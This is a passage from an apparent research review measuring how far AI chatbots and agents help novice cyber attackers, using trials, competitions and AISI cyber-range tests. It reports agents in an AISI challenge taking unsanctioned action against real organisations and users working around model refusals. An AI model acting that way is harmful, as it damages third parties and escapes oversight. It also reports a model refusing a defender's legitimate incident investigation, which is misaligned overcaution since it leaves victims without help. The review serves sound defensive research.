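This limit is weaker against attackers who will take any open target, and the main limit on them may be economic. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost barely depends on the number of victims from attacks that require effort for each victim. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* adds that criminals who want a profit need either the first kind of attack or an efficient way to find viable targets, so many technically possible attacks are not worth carrying out.

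In the example, an attacker makes about 17 attempts for each success, so to break even, a success has to be worth at least 17 times what an attempt costs. If only 1% of networks are unprotected, the figure rises to 36. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows that as viable victims become rarer, the fraction of them that an attacker can profitably pursue falls dramatically. This may help explain why only 3% of businesses in the UK survey reported a cyber crime other than phishing (sending deceptive messages) in the previous year, although 19% lacked up-to-date malware protection. Some victims never notice a break-in, so the true gap is probably smaller.

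Automation weakens the economic limit because failed attempts take less of the attacker's time. An expert who needs a day for each attempt won't make 17 for a small reward, but a planner that runs unattended might. A novice with access to 59 networks still has to turn that access into money, which planners don't do. People who attack for attention or amusement don't need a profit, so the limit Herley describes does little to deter them.

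### The case for publishing and the case against

What novices can download depends partly on what researchers choose to release. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025; since updated to include papers from 2026) examines how researchers handle that choice. It covers 54 papers whose main contribution is an AI system that carries out attacks, and categorizes what each one reports about ethics.

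Of the papers, 57% recognised that their system was dual-use, meaning that it could serve attackers as well as defenders, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. Precautions such as isolating the test network were described in 91% of the papers, but these protect the experiment and do not prevent misuse once somebody else has the tool. Of all the papers, 39% released their code, and another 11% published their attack prompts without the full code. Only 7% said that they had withheld or restricted code for security reasons.

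Happe and Cito could count only the countermeasures that researchers reported. In 43% of the papers, researchers didn't state whether their system was available, and some may have withheld it deliberately. On Happe and Cito's most charitable reading, 70% of the papers had some countermeasure. They also defined a concrete measure narrowly, as restricting access, reporting vulnerabilities or ways around a model's safeguards, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general advice, such as keeping systems secure, raises the share of papers with a concrete measure from 15% to about a third.

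Researchers who released code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often than those who didn't (70% to 44%), and the two groups reported concrete measures equally often. Only two of the 54 papers said that future models would make their system easier to misuse. By comparison, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues were unusually careful, since they discussed misuse directly and withheld specific components because of it.

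The most common benefit that researchers claimed, in 72% of the papers, was relieving a shortage of security testers or "democratizing security". Both this benefit and the worry about misuse assume that software can replace an expert. If a small charity can test its network without hiring a specialist, the tool must supply some of the specialist's knowledge, and it will supply the same knowledge to an unskilled attacker. If the tool works only for specialists, neither the charity nor the attacker gains much. Researchers therefore can't claim the full benefit and also dismiss the risk on the grounds that using the tool takes expertise.

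They can consistently claim both only if something helps the defender more than the attacker. Disabled defences do, because the charity can make an exception for the tool on its own computers and an outsider can't. Missing parts give the defender no such advantage, since the charity's part-time administrator is no better at writing attack actions than a novice criminal is. Landauer and colleagues found that creating new attacks usually required programming skill, whoever the user was. Withholding strong actions is therefore a real safeguard, but it reduces the benefit to unskilled defenders along with the danger from unskilled attackers. Relying on defences to block remote agents doesn't have this drawback.

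Publishing attack planners can help unskilled defenders, and it also lets researchers check one another's results. Holm and Helgeson released their data, but other researchers can't run Lore on their own networks to see whether it still compromises 97% of the machines. Restrictions can also hinder defenders when they are responding to an attack. Happe and colleagues describe how an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, its preferred model refused to help because of cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

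Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about how to disclose software weaknesses. Supporters of full disclosure want to publish them so that software makers have to fix them. Others prefer to tell the maker privately and publish after a repair. Happe and colleagues argue that private disclosure is not feasible in practice for a general-purpose attack agent, because the agent doesn't target one particular flaw and so there is no single maker to warn. A planner with a replaceable action library has the same problem.

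Governments have tried export controls, with mixed results. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list of controlled items. The change hindered ordinary research, including sharing information about vulnerabilities across borders. After protests, the United States declined to implement the change as written, and the members narrowed it.

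Structured access is a middle course in which people use a system through a service that its provider can monitor and restrict. Happe and colleagues recommend it for models with strong attack capabilities, along with customer identity checks. They concede that people get around such safeguards and that the companies controlling access could deny it unfairly. Structured access also suits models better than planners, because a provider can keep a large model on its own computers, while a planner is a small program that runs on a laptop.

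Academic conferences have more direct influence, because researchers want to publish there. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six leading security conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, IEEE EuroS&P, ACM CCS, NDSS and ACM AsiaCCS. All six can reject papers that don't comply, but their requirements differ widely. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. It requires an ethics section that identifies who could be affected, weighs benefits against harms, and either describes measures to reduce the harms or lists the harms that remain. IEEE S&P also requires a separate ethics section. Only 37% of the 54 papers had one. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote a sentence or two to ethics. None of the six requires every paper to discuss dual use.

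Most of the 54 papers predate these rules, so they provide a baseline for judging whether the rules work. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will do enough. Researchers can satisfy most of the requirements by describing possible harms, and many already describe harms without preventing them. Testing on an isolated network with no human participants doesn't usually trigger an ethics review, and a tool that automates known attacks reveals no new vulnerability to report. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly how researchers will release their code and how defenders can protect themselves against it. But conferences can't control what researchers post online without submitting it. Of the 19 papers in the audit that they found only as preprints, 68% came with code or prompts that anyone could use, compared with 40% of the 35 from peer-reviewed venues.

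## What trials with human participants found

Researchers can test whether a tool still requires expertise by giving it to novices and comparing them with similar novices who don't have it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random, so skill and motivation don't affect who gets it. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must then come from having the tool.

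The main trials in cyber security have tested AI chatbots, not planners such as Caldera or Bounty Hunter. A chatbot can suggest the next step and write code for it, but the user has to carry the step out. The trials therefore test the claim about planners only indirectly. Unlike the tool demonstrations, they measure how novices perform with and without advice from software.

### Decisions that shape the answer

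Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running randomised trials of this kind, in fields from biology to software engineering. Most of the difficulties the interviewees described come from choices that researchers make before the trial starts.

Researchers have to decide who counts as a novice. Criminals don't volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit people such as students or professionals, who have different motives. A volunteer may give up after a frustrating afternoon when someone hoping for a ransom would not. Participants can also be new to hacking, new to AI, or both. One interviewee expected AI to give little help to people who had never used it, because they don't know how to use it, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure participants' AI skill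 beforehand and balance it across the groups, or give everyone introductory training.

The control group's tools determine whether a trial measures marginal uplift or the gain over having nothing. Participants assigned to work without AI can also cheat by opening a free chatbot in another window, whereas patients in a drug trial would struggle to get the drug themselves. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed unaided and 40% succeed with AI, and that a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI. The control group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to cheating. Paying people to succeed makes them try harder, as a criminal would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

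A trial can also cover only a few of the ways into a network, so finding no uplift on those doesn't rule out uplift on the others. An interviewee working on a cyber security study worried that its practice networks might not resemble real ones, in which case "who cares about the uplift that's given?"

Researchers also have to decide how much time participants get and what counts as success. Completing a whole attack is closest to what matters outside the laboratory, but if few novices manage it, researchers have few successes to compare. Counting completed stages yields more data, though a novice who completes three of four stages hasn't reached the goal.

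Finally, the AI model may change during the trial. The same interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the older version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions of the model.

### Meta's study of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported an early study in which 62 Meta employees attacked practice computers with and without help from the company's model, Llama 3 405B. Half of the volunteers were experts in offensive security. The other half, the study's novices, had technical backgrounds but weren't security experts. Everyone first spent an hour on one challenge using ordinary search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model's help.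 The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed. A typical attack has four phases: exploring the network, identifying a weakness, exploiting it, and gaining higher privileges.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and finished each about nine minutes faster. Experts using it completed 6% fewer phases and were less than two minutes faster per phase. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

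The study has a real strength, which is that it compares each person with themselves. Differences in skill between people then matter less, and with only 31 people in each half they could otherwise have swamped everything else. But the fixed order blurs the result. By the time anyone used the model, they had already had an hour's practice. If the model improves a person's score by $u$ and the practice improves it by $l$, the study measures $u + l$ and can't separate the two. The usual remedy is to have half the volunteers use the model first. Their assisted hour would then beat their unassisted hour by only $u - l$, and averaging the two halves removes the practice effect:

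$$\frac{(u + l) + (u - l)}{2} = u$$

This works only if people learn as much in an hour with the model as in an hour without it. They might learn more with it, or use it to avoid learning anything, so separate randomised groups are safer.

The direction of the study's overall bias is unknown. Volunteers used the model in the second hour, so practice would have favoured it, and if that were the only bias, the lack of a clear benefit would be fairly convincing. But Wan and colleagues also list influences that could have worked against the model. The second hour sometimes ran into volunteers' meetings, and some volunteers were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted complete output for the observers. The researchers also say that the study could detect only large effects.

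One of the experienced volunteers said the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". That is one person's opinion of a 2024 model, but it matches the main weakness of ordinary planners, which can choose steps well and still lack a working action. In a separate test on a Windows machine, the model ran 85 times without human help and never successfully exploited anything.

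### RAND's randomised trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much stronger test, a randomised trial run at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The trial was designed to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

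The researchers reported results separately for novices and for "technical participants". In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the same team (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the technical participants had a background in cyber security, and that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. Meta's novices had one hour. They also had technical backgrounds, so they may have been more like RAND's technical participants than its novices.

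The trial included three complete attack chains. Nearly everyone failed the two harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The completion results were generally not statistically significant in either group, and neither were the differences in speed.

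Aguirre and colleagues think the larger estimates for novices may reflect skill-levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. Researchers have seen this in other kinds of work. It would support the claim about unskilled attackers more directly than a general improvement would, because it would mean that AI partly replaces skill. But the team describes its evidence for skill-levelling as limited.

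The speed figures cover only people who finished, so they need particular care. Randomisation made the two groups alike at the start, but the finishers in each group may still differ. The novices who finish without help are probably the most able in their group. If AI also helps some slower people finish, their times raise the AI group's average time, while similar people in the control group never finish and so aren't counted. The ratio of 2.2 would then understate how much AI speeds up a given person. But if few people finished, one or two unusually quick ones could also have pushed the ratio up.

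### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, and did less to improve their performance across all the tasks.

This kind of help might do little for the final result because an attacker has to get through every stage. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of getting through the first of four stages and a 30% chance at each of the others. Multiplied together, these give about a 1% chance of finishing. If AI doubles the first figure to 80%, the chance of finishing also doubles, but only to about 2%. The later stages are the bottleneck, and a novice who gets stuck there will have learned something without gaining access.

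If AI helps people continue who would otherwise have dropped out, the AI users who reach the later questions are probably less able on average than the unaided people who reach them. Comparing only the people who reached those questions would then make AI look less helpful at the later stages than it is.

The motivational part also makes the result harder to interpret. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, so some of the benefit could come from expecting help. That would distort a study of how good a model is, but it's arguably part of what a misuse study is meant to measure, since a would-be criminal also knows they have a chatbot. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep patching known vulnerabilities.

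The models' refusals may have reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured the value of models with working safeguards, and someone using an equally capable open-weight model that doesn't refuse might gain more.

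The refusal figures don't measure how much more the model would have helped without safeguards. People who asked for more ambitious help presumably met more refusals, so comparing them with people who met none would mix up the effect of the refusals with differences in what people attempted. Measuring the effect of the safeguards would require a third randomised group using the same model without them, but giving members of the public such a model could be risky.

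### What "not significant" means

A result that misses the usual 5% threshold for significance may only mean that the trial was too small to tell whether the tool helps, so it doesn't show that the tool is useless.

An invented example of about the right size makes this clearer. If both halves of the RAND trial had divided evenly by skill, there would have been about 40 novices with AI and 40 without. Suppose that 20% of the unaided novices and 38% of the assisted ones finished the easiest chain, a difference of 18 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

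$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{40} + \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{40}} \approx 0.099$$

or about 10 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −1.5 to +37.5 points. It includes zero, so the result isn't significant. It also includes a gain of 35 points, which would nearly triple the success rate. The data in this example fit a large benefit about as well as they fit none, and they fit a benefit of around 18 points best. "AI gave novices no uplift" would be a poor summary of them.

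A trial of this size would probably miss a real 18-point effect. If the true success rates were 20% and 38%, its chance of finding a statistically significant difference (its statistical power) would be only about 44%. The two standards of proof proposed for uplift studies, one by Vaccaro and colleagues and one in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, would require far more participants.

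| Chance of detecting the 18-point effect | Threshold for significance | Novices needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 5% | 40 |
| 80% | 5% | 96 |
| 95% | 5% | 159 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 242 |

The last two rows require 300 to 500 novices, not counting any technical participants. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. The ChatGPT trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was also too small to give statistically significant results.

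Skill-levelling is harder to establish than uplift, because it requires comparing the gains of two groups rather than measuring the gain of one. Suppose that, in the same invented trial, 50% of technical participants finished unaided and 55% finished with AI. The novices' gain of 18 points is 13 points larger than this 5-point gain, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +42 points, so AI could have helped the technical participants more and still produced these results. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If more than 82% of them could finish the easiest chain unaided, for example, they could not have gained 18 points on it.

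On the harder chains, by contrast, nearly everyone in both groups failed, which left almost no successes to compare. Such results still put a useful upper limit on novices' success rate, but the limit is not very low. If none of 40 assisted novices finished a chain, their true success rate could still be as high as 7%. That would reassure a company worried about one particular novice, but much less so if thousands of them were trying.

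Meta and RAND both found larger gains for the less skilled group, in studies with different people, models and tasks. Together, the two results are better evidence than either alone, but both estimates are uncertain enough that they could easily agree by chance.

### The NeuroGrid competition

Hack The Box, the company whose simulated targets Meta had used, has data on many more people. In November 2025 it held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour online competition with 36 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players retrieve a hidden string to prove they succeeded. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. It found that 87 of the AI teams (roughly 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the human-only teams (roughly 46%).

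The company calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but teams chose whether to use AI. Those that entered with a working AI agent may well have been more committed or more technically able than the average human-only team. Across all teams that made an attempt, the company puts the AI teams' advantage at 3.2 to 1. However, more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some of them may barely have tried. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%, an advantage of 1.7 to 1.

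That larger figure is partly due to how the company calculated it. It averaged the ratios for each challenge so that the most popular challenges wouldn't dominate, but this gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. If 80% of AI teams and 40% of human-only teams solved one challenge, and 5% and 1% solved another, the average ratio would be 3.5, although the AI teams solved only about twice as many challenges overall.

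Whether weaker teams gained more or less from AI depends on the measure.

| Teams compared | AI teams' advantage in solve rate | AI teams' advantage in speed |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was largest across the whole field and shrank towards the top, as skill-levelling would predict, while their advantage in speed grew. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) took its headline from this result. The headline is right about speed, but the article also says that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges, which matters more than the lost speed in judging who can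 attack.

The tiers are weak evidence about beginners because Hack The Box grouped teams by where they finished in the competition, which AI affects. Beginners with an excellent agent could have finished in the top tier, and experts with a badly configured one near the bottom. The top tier may also have been very small. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, its figure of 4.1 rests on six AI teams. The NeuroGrid speed ratios, like RAND's, cover only those who succeeded.

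Hack The Box, which sells cyber security training, concludes in its report that employers should invest in training people to work with AI. The report calls the gains of entry-level staff a "productivity illusion" because they solve more challenges but lack the knowledge to check the AI's work. This is a sensible worry for an employer, but an attacker can get into a network without understanding how.

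The competition showed one limit of late-2025 agents. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32, and three challenges were not solved by any AI team.

### Beginners with newer AI

Trials like RAND's take so long that better models have replaced the ones tested by the time the results are out. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but they have to recruit new people to repeat a trial. By June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues had found that an AI agent could solve all the challenges from RAND's trial, so the participants' near-universal failure on the harder chains no longer reflects what a novice can get from AI.

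A 2025 biology laboratory trial found that chatbots hadn't helped novices. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill may not have been the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A disappointing trial can therefore reflect the limits of the software as well as those of its users, though only the users' limits last.

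Paskov and colleagues quote an interviewee who thinks that people confuse how much users get out of AI now with how much they would get out of the same model after a few more years of learning to use it. RAND's trial measured something close to the first. Whether to release a model also depends on the second, especially if the model is open-weight, because its maker can't withdraw it.

Evidence about beginners with AI agents is more recent and much less rigorous. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who attempted capture-the-flag challenges using an agentic attack framework, a package that connects language models to security tools. A single case can show where a beginner gets confused, but not what the student would have achieved without the framework. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity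 Competitions* (2026) describes a live university event where 41 volunteers all had an AI assistant, while AI agents attempted the same challenges by themselves. This design can show whether people improve or worsen the AI's results, but it can't measure how much the assistant helped the volunteers because there was no unassisted group.

The largest body of evidence on beginners comes from picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of its records in *Skill or Shortcut?*. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026, nearly half did, which was more than double the 2025 share. Nearly a quarter solved three or more in 2026, compared with 6% in 2021. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes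 in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026.

Nobody recorded who used AI, so Kearns and colleagues infer its role by ruling out other explanations. They say the challenges were no easier than before. They also rule out leaked answers, because leaks usually produce a late cluster of solutions among lower-ranked players, but in 2026 people solved new challenges as soon as the competition opened. Both arguments are fairly persuasive.

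Their argument that the newer students weren't simply more talented is weaker. They point out that the share of returning players who rose in the rankings at their second competition fell from 84% before AI tools were widely available to 41% after 2023. But rankings are relative, so stronger newcomers would push returning players down whether the newcomers were more talented or had help from AI. Still, it is hard to believe that first-time students became twice as good in a single year for a reason unrelated to AI.

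This isn't a trial, so it can't reliably measure uplift, and some first-time participants may have learned their skills elsewhere. But a change this large and sudden is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI does little for beginners. It happened in the year after most of RAND's participants, who struggled with chatbots, had finished.

The records also show that some beginners didn't check their AI agents' answers. Kearns and colleagues describe participants whose agents found invented answers on websites that claimed to have the solutions, and submitted them. Some of these participants then wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification, explaining that they hadn't meant to cheat, and others asked them to have the misleading websites taken down.

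## What AI agents can do with an unskilled operator

Researchers have tested AI agents on simulated intrusions far more often than they have tested novices using those agents. The agent tests provide only indirect evidence about novices. If an agent completes an attack after a plain request, the user's expertise may not matter much.

The inference carries over to real attackers only if the attacker can obtain the agent and get it running, the model does not refuse, the real target resembles the one in the test, and someone notices when the agent is stuck or wrong.

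A novice needs all of these at once, so the chances multiply. Suppose an agent takes over 90% of test networks. Suppose also that half the novices who want the agent can get it running, that the model cooperates with a fifth of those, that a tenth of their targets resemble the test network, and that half of them can keep the agent on course. With these invented figures, the share who succeed is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0045$$

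or about one in 220. Raising the agent's own success rate to 100% would hardly change this, while a model that never refused would multiply it by five. A higher test score matters more if it also means that the agent can handle better-defended targets or needs less supervision.

A test of what agents can do for novices must also use requests as plain as a novice's. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security firms Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten challenges modelled on real flaws. The agents were highly proficient when the researchers directed them to a particular task, but did less well with the looser direction of a realistic attack. This suggests that knowing where to direct an agent was still a useful skill in late 2025.

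### RAND's retest

For their retest, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than US$20 in usage fees. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to work around hung processes.

RAND's test comes closer to measuring uplift than most agent tests do, because the trial by Aguirre and colleagues measured how often unaided novices succeeded on the same targets. On the harder chains, their success rate was close to zero. If novices using Claude Code did as well as the agent did in RAND's test, their uplift on those chains would be close to 100 percentage points.

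But the researchers operated the agent themselves. They knew the challenges, so they could tell whether an attack was complete, and they could recognise a hung process that a novice might have kept waiting for. These skills seem minor, and many novices could probably learn them, but the retest didn't measure whether they would. Sperisen and colleagues also accept that some non-technical people would find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because a chatbot can talk someone through the installation.

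The models' training data might also have included the challenges, a possibility Sperisen and colleagues don't discuss when summarising their findings. Participants in the human trial finished in January 2026 and Opus 4.6 came out in February, so any solutions they posted online had little time to reach its training data. Older material would be a bigger concern if RAND had adapted its challenges from public ones.

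How much any memorization matters depends on what was memorized. Real targets often have known flaws with published descriptions, and an agent that can reproduce those descriptions from its training data saves a novice the trouble of finding them. A memorized solution to one particular challenge would not help in the same way, because no such solution exists for a stranger's network.

The agents' results weren't entirely independent of each other either. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another model's progress against a target, which saved it time and money. They consider this a danger in itself, since an agent might do the same on a system that its owners had only partly repaired. Because of that head start, at least one of the recorded times and costs also understates the work of starting from nothing.

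Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They argue that script kiddies used to depend on skilled programmers to prepare their attack code, whereas Claude Code writes and runs it on demand. If so, the argument that missing parts will limit misuse no longer holds for targets with known flaws. The retest supports this fairly well for undefended practice targets. There is less evidence from novices themselves, though *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues), a benchmark from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that novices with AI-written code got nearly one step further per task on average than novices with only the internet.

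### When the agent is wrong

An agent can report a weakness that isn't there, and a novice has little basis for doubting it. The security company Forescout tested whether someone with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities, first through a chat window and later with agents. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, some publicly available models could do both without elaborate prompting, but false positives were still common and only a few models handled the harder tasks well.

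False positives probably hurt a novice attacker less than they hurt a novice defender. A company that believes a false report may spend a week repairing something that works. An attacker soon finds out, because an exploit for a nonexistent flaw gives no access, and the agent can move on to something else. The attacker loses some time and usage fees, and has to deal with any attention the failed attempts attract.

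An agent that acts against the wrong target is harder to notice and may do more harm. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how this happened to specialists. AISI ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, giving the agents open internet access and disabling some safety filters. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team found out on 28 July 2026, when it detected unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems, and contained the incident within about an hour.

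A novice at home has no security team monitoring outgoing traffic. An agent that strays like this might never reach the intended victim, and it might expose its operator to the police. It could also damage an organisation the operator had never heard of, so poor supervision can make an attacker both less successful and more harmful.

### How far agents get through a long attack

A cyber range is a simulated network built for training or testing. AISI uses ranges to measure how far an agent gets through a long attack without help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

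The researchers counted completed steps so they could measure progress before any model could finish. With the same computing budget, the average on the corporate range rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past three.

The steps aren't equally difficult. The run that completed 22 of 32 steps (69%) covered only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that AISI estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack. AISI has since raised that estimate to roughly 20 hours, so these comparisons are approximate.

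The computing budget matters because an operator can increase it without knowing anything about security. AISI measures the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It found that progress rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

$$\text{steps} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. If Opus 4.6 had gained the full 59%, its average would have risen from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. Another tenfold increase would then raise it to about 21.4, if the pattern held that far.

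AISI notes that a bigger budget requires "no specific technical sophistication from the operator", so money can replace some skill. The amounts are small at first. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. At the same rate, a billion tokens would cost about $850. But an attacker has to pay ten times as much for each further performance gain of the same size, so waiting for a better model soon makes more sense than spending more on a weak one.

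In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected users, became the first model to complete the corporate range, known as "The Last Ones". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version then finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts.

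These attacks are complete only from the point after the initial break-in, where the agent starts. Both ranges simulate small, undefended networks, and AISI's experts planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them so that a route existed. A novice with a real target would first have to break in, and the network might not be as weak.

### Tests that have become too easy

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks that each require one or a few skills. It summarises the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes under a tight limit on tokens. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate.

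Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could no longer measure their horizons properly. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt, and the longest task in the collection is 12 hours. Such a test, which researchers call saturated, can show that a model is at least that good, but it can't distinguish a model that can barely complete a 12-hour task from one that could complete a month's work.

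Models still fail many of the challenges in FrontierCyber, a test in which they look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. But novices mostly don't need a model that can solve these challenges, because an attacker who will accept any victim can use flaws that are already public.

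### Zero Energy

AISI responded to saturation with a much harder range called Zero Energy. On 1 December 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run.

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed areas for corporate, management and research systems. The protections included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on the machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

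The agents began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, describes the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median cost is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its reliability is still somewhat uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this about 5% of the time. All twelve runs used the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about how many other networks the model could take over.

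How the Astra models succeeded matters more to the arguments about attack planners than how fast they were. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Bounty Hunter could reach its goal only after its developers had written the necessary actions, whereas the Astra models created what they needed during the attack. They succeeded with automated security software running, so the developers' assumption that antivirus software will stop the tool doesn't carry over to agents like these.

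Zero Energy still differed from a real company in ways that probably made it easier to attack. No security team was watching, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked badly with the software that simulated the machines. The systems lacked the last few months of security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI accepts that the agents effectively started with a foothold inside the network, and plans to test the outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

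Other differences from a real company network could have made the attack easier or harder. The test network had no cloud services, no real users and little of the old equipment that builds up in most companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network offers fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The agents also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up.

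The operator did little, since the agents received only the objective. But specialists had written that objective, and it specified exactly what the agents had to obtain to prove their control. A novice would more likely ask the agent for the company's research and leave it to work out what that involved. A model able to invent its own methods could presumably work that out too. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker of any skill level.

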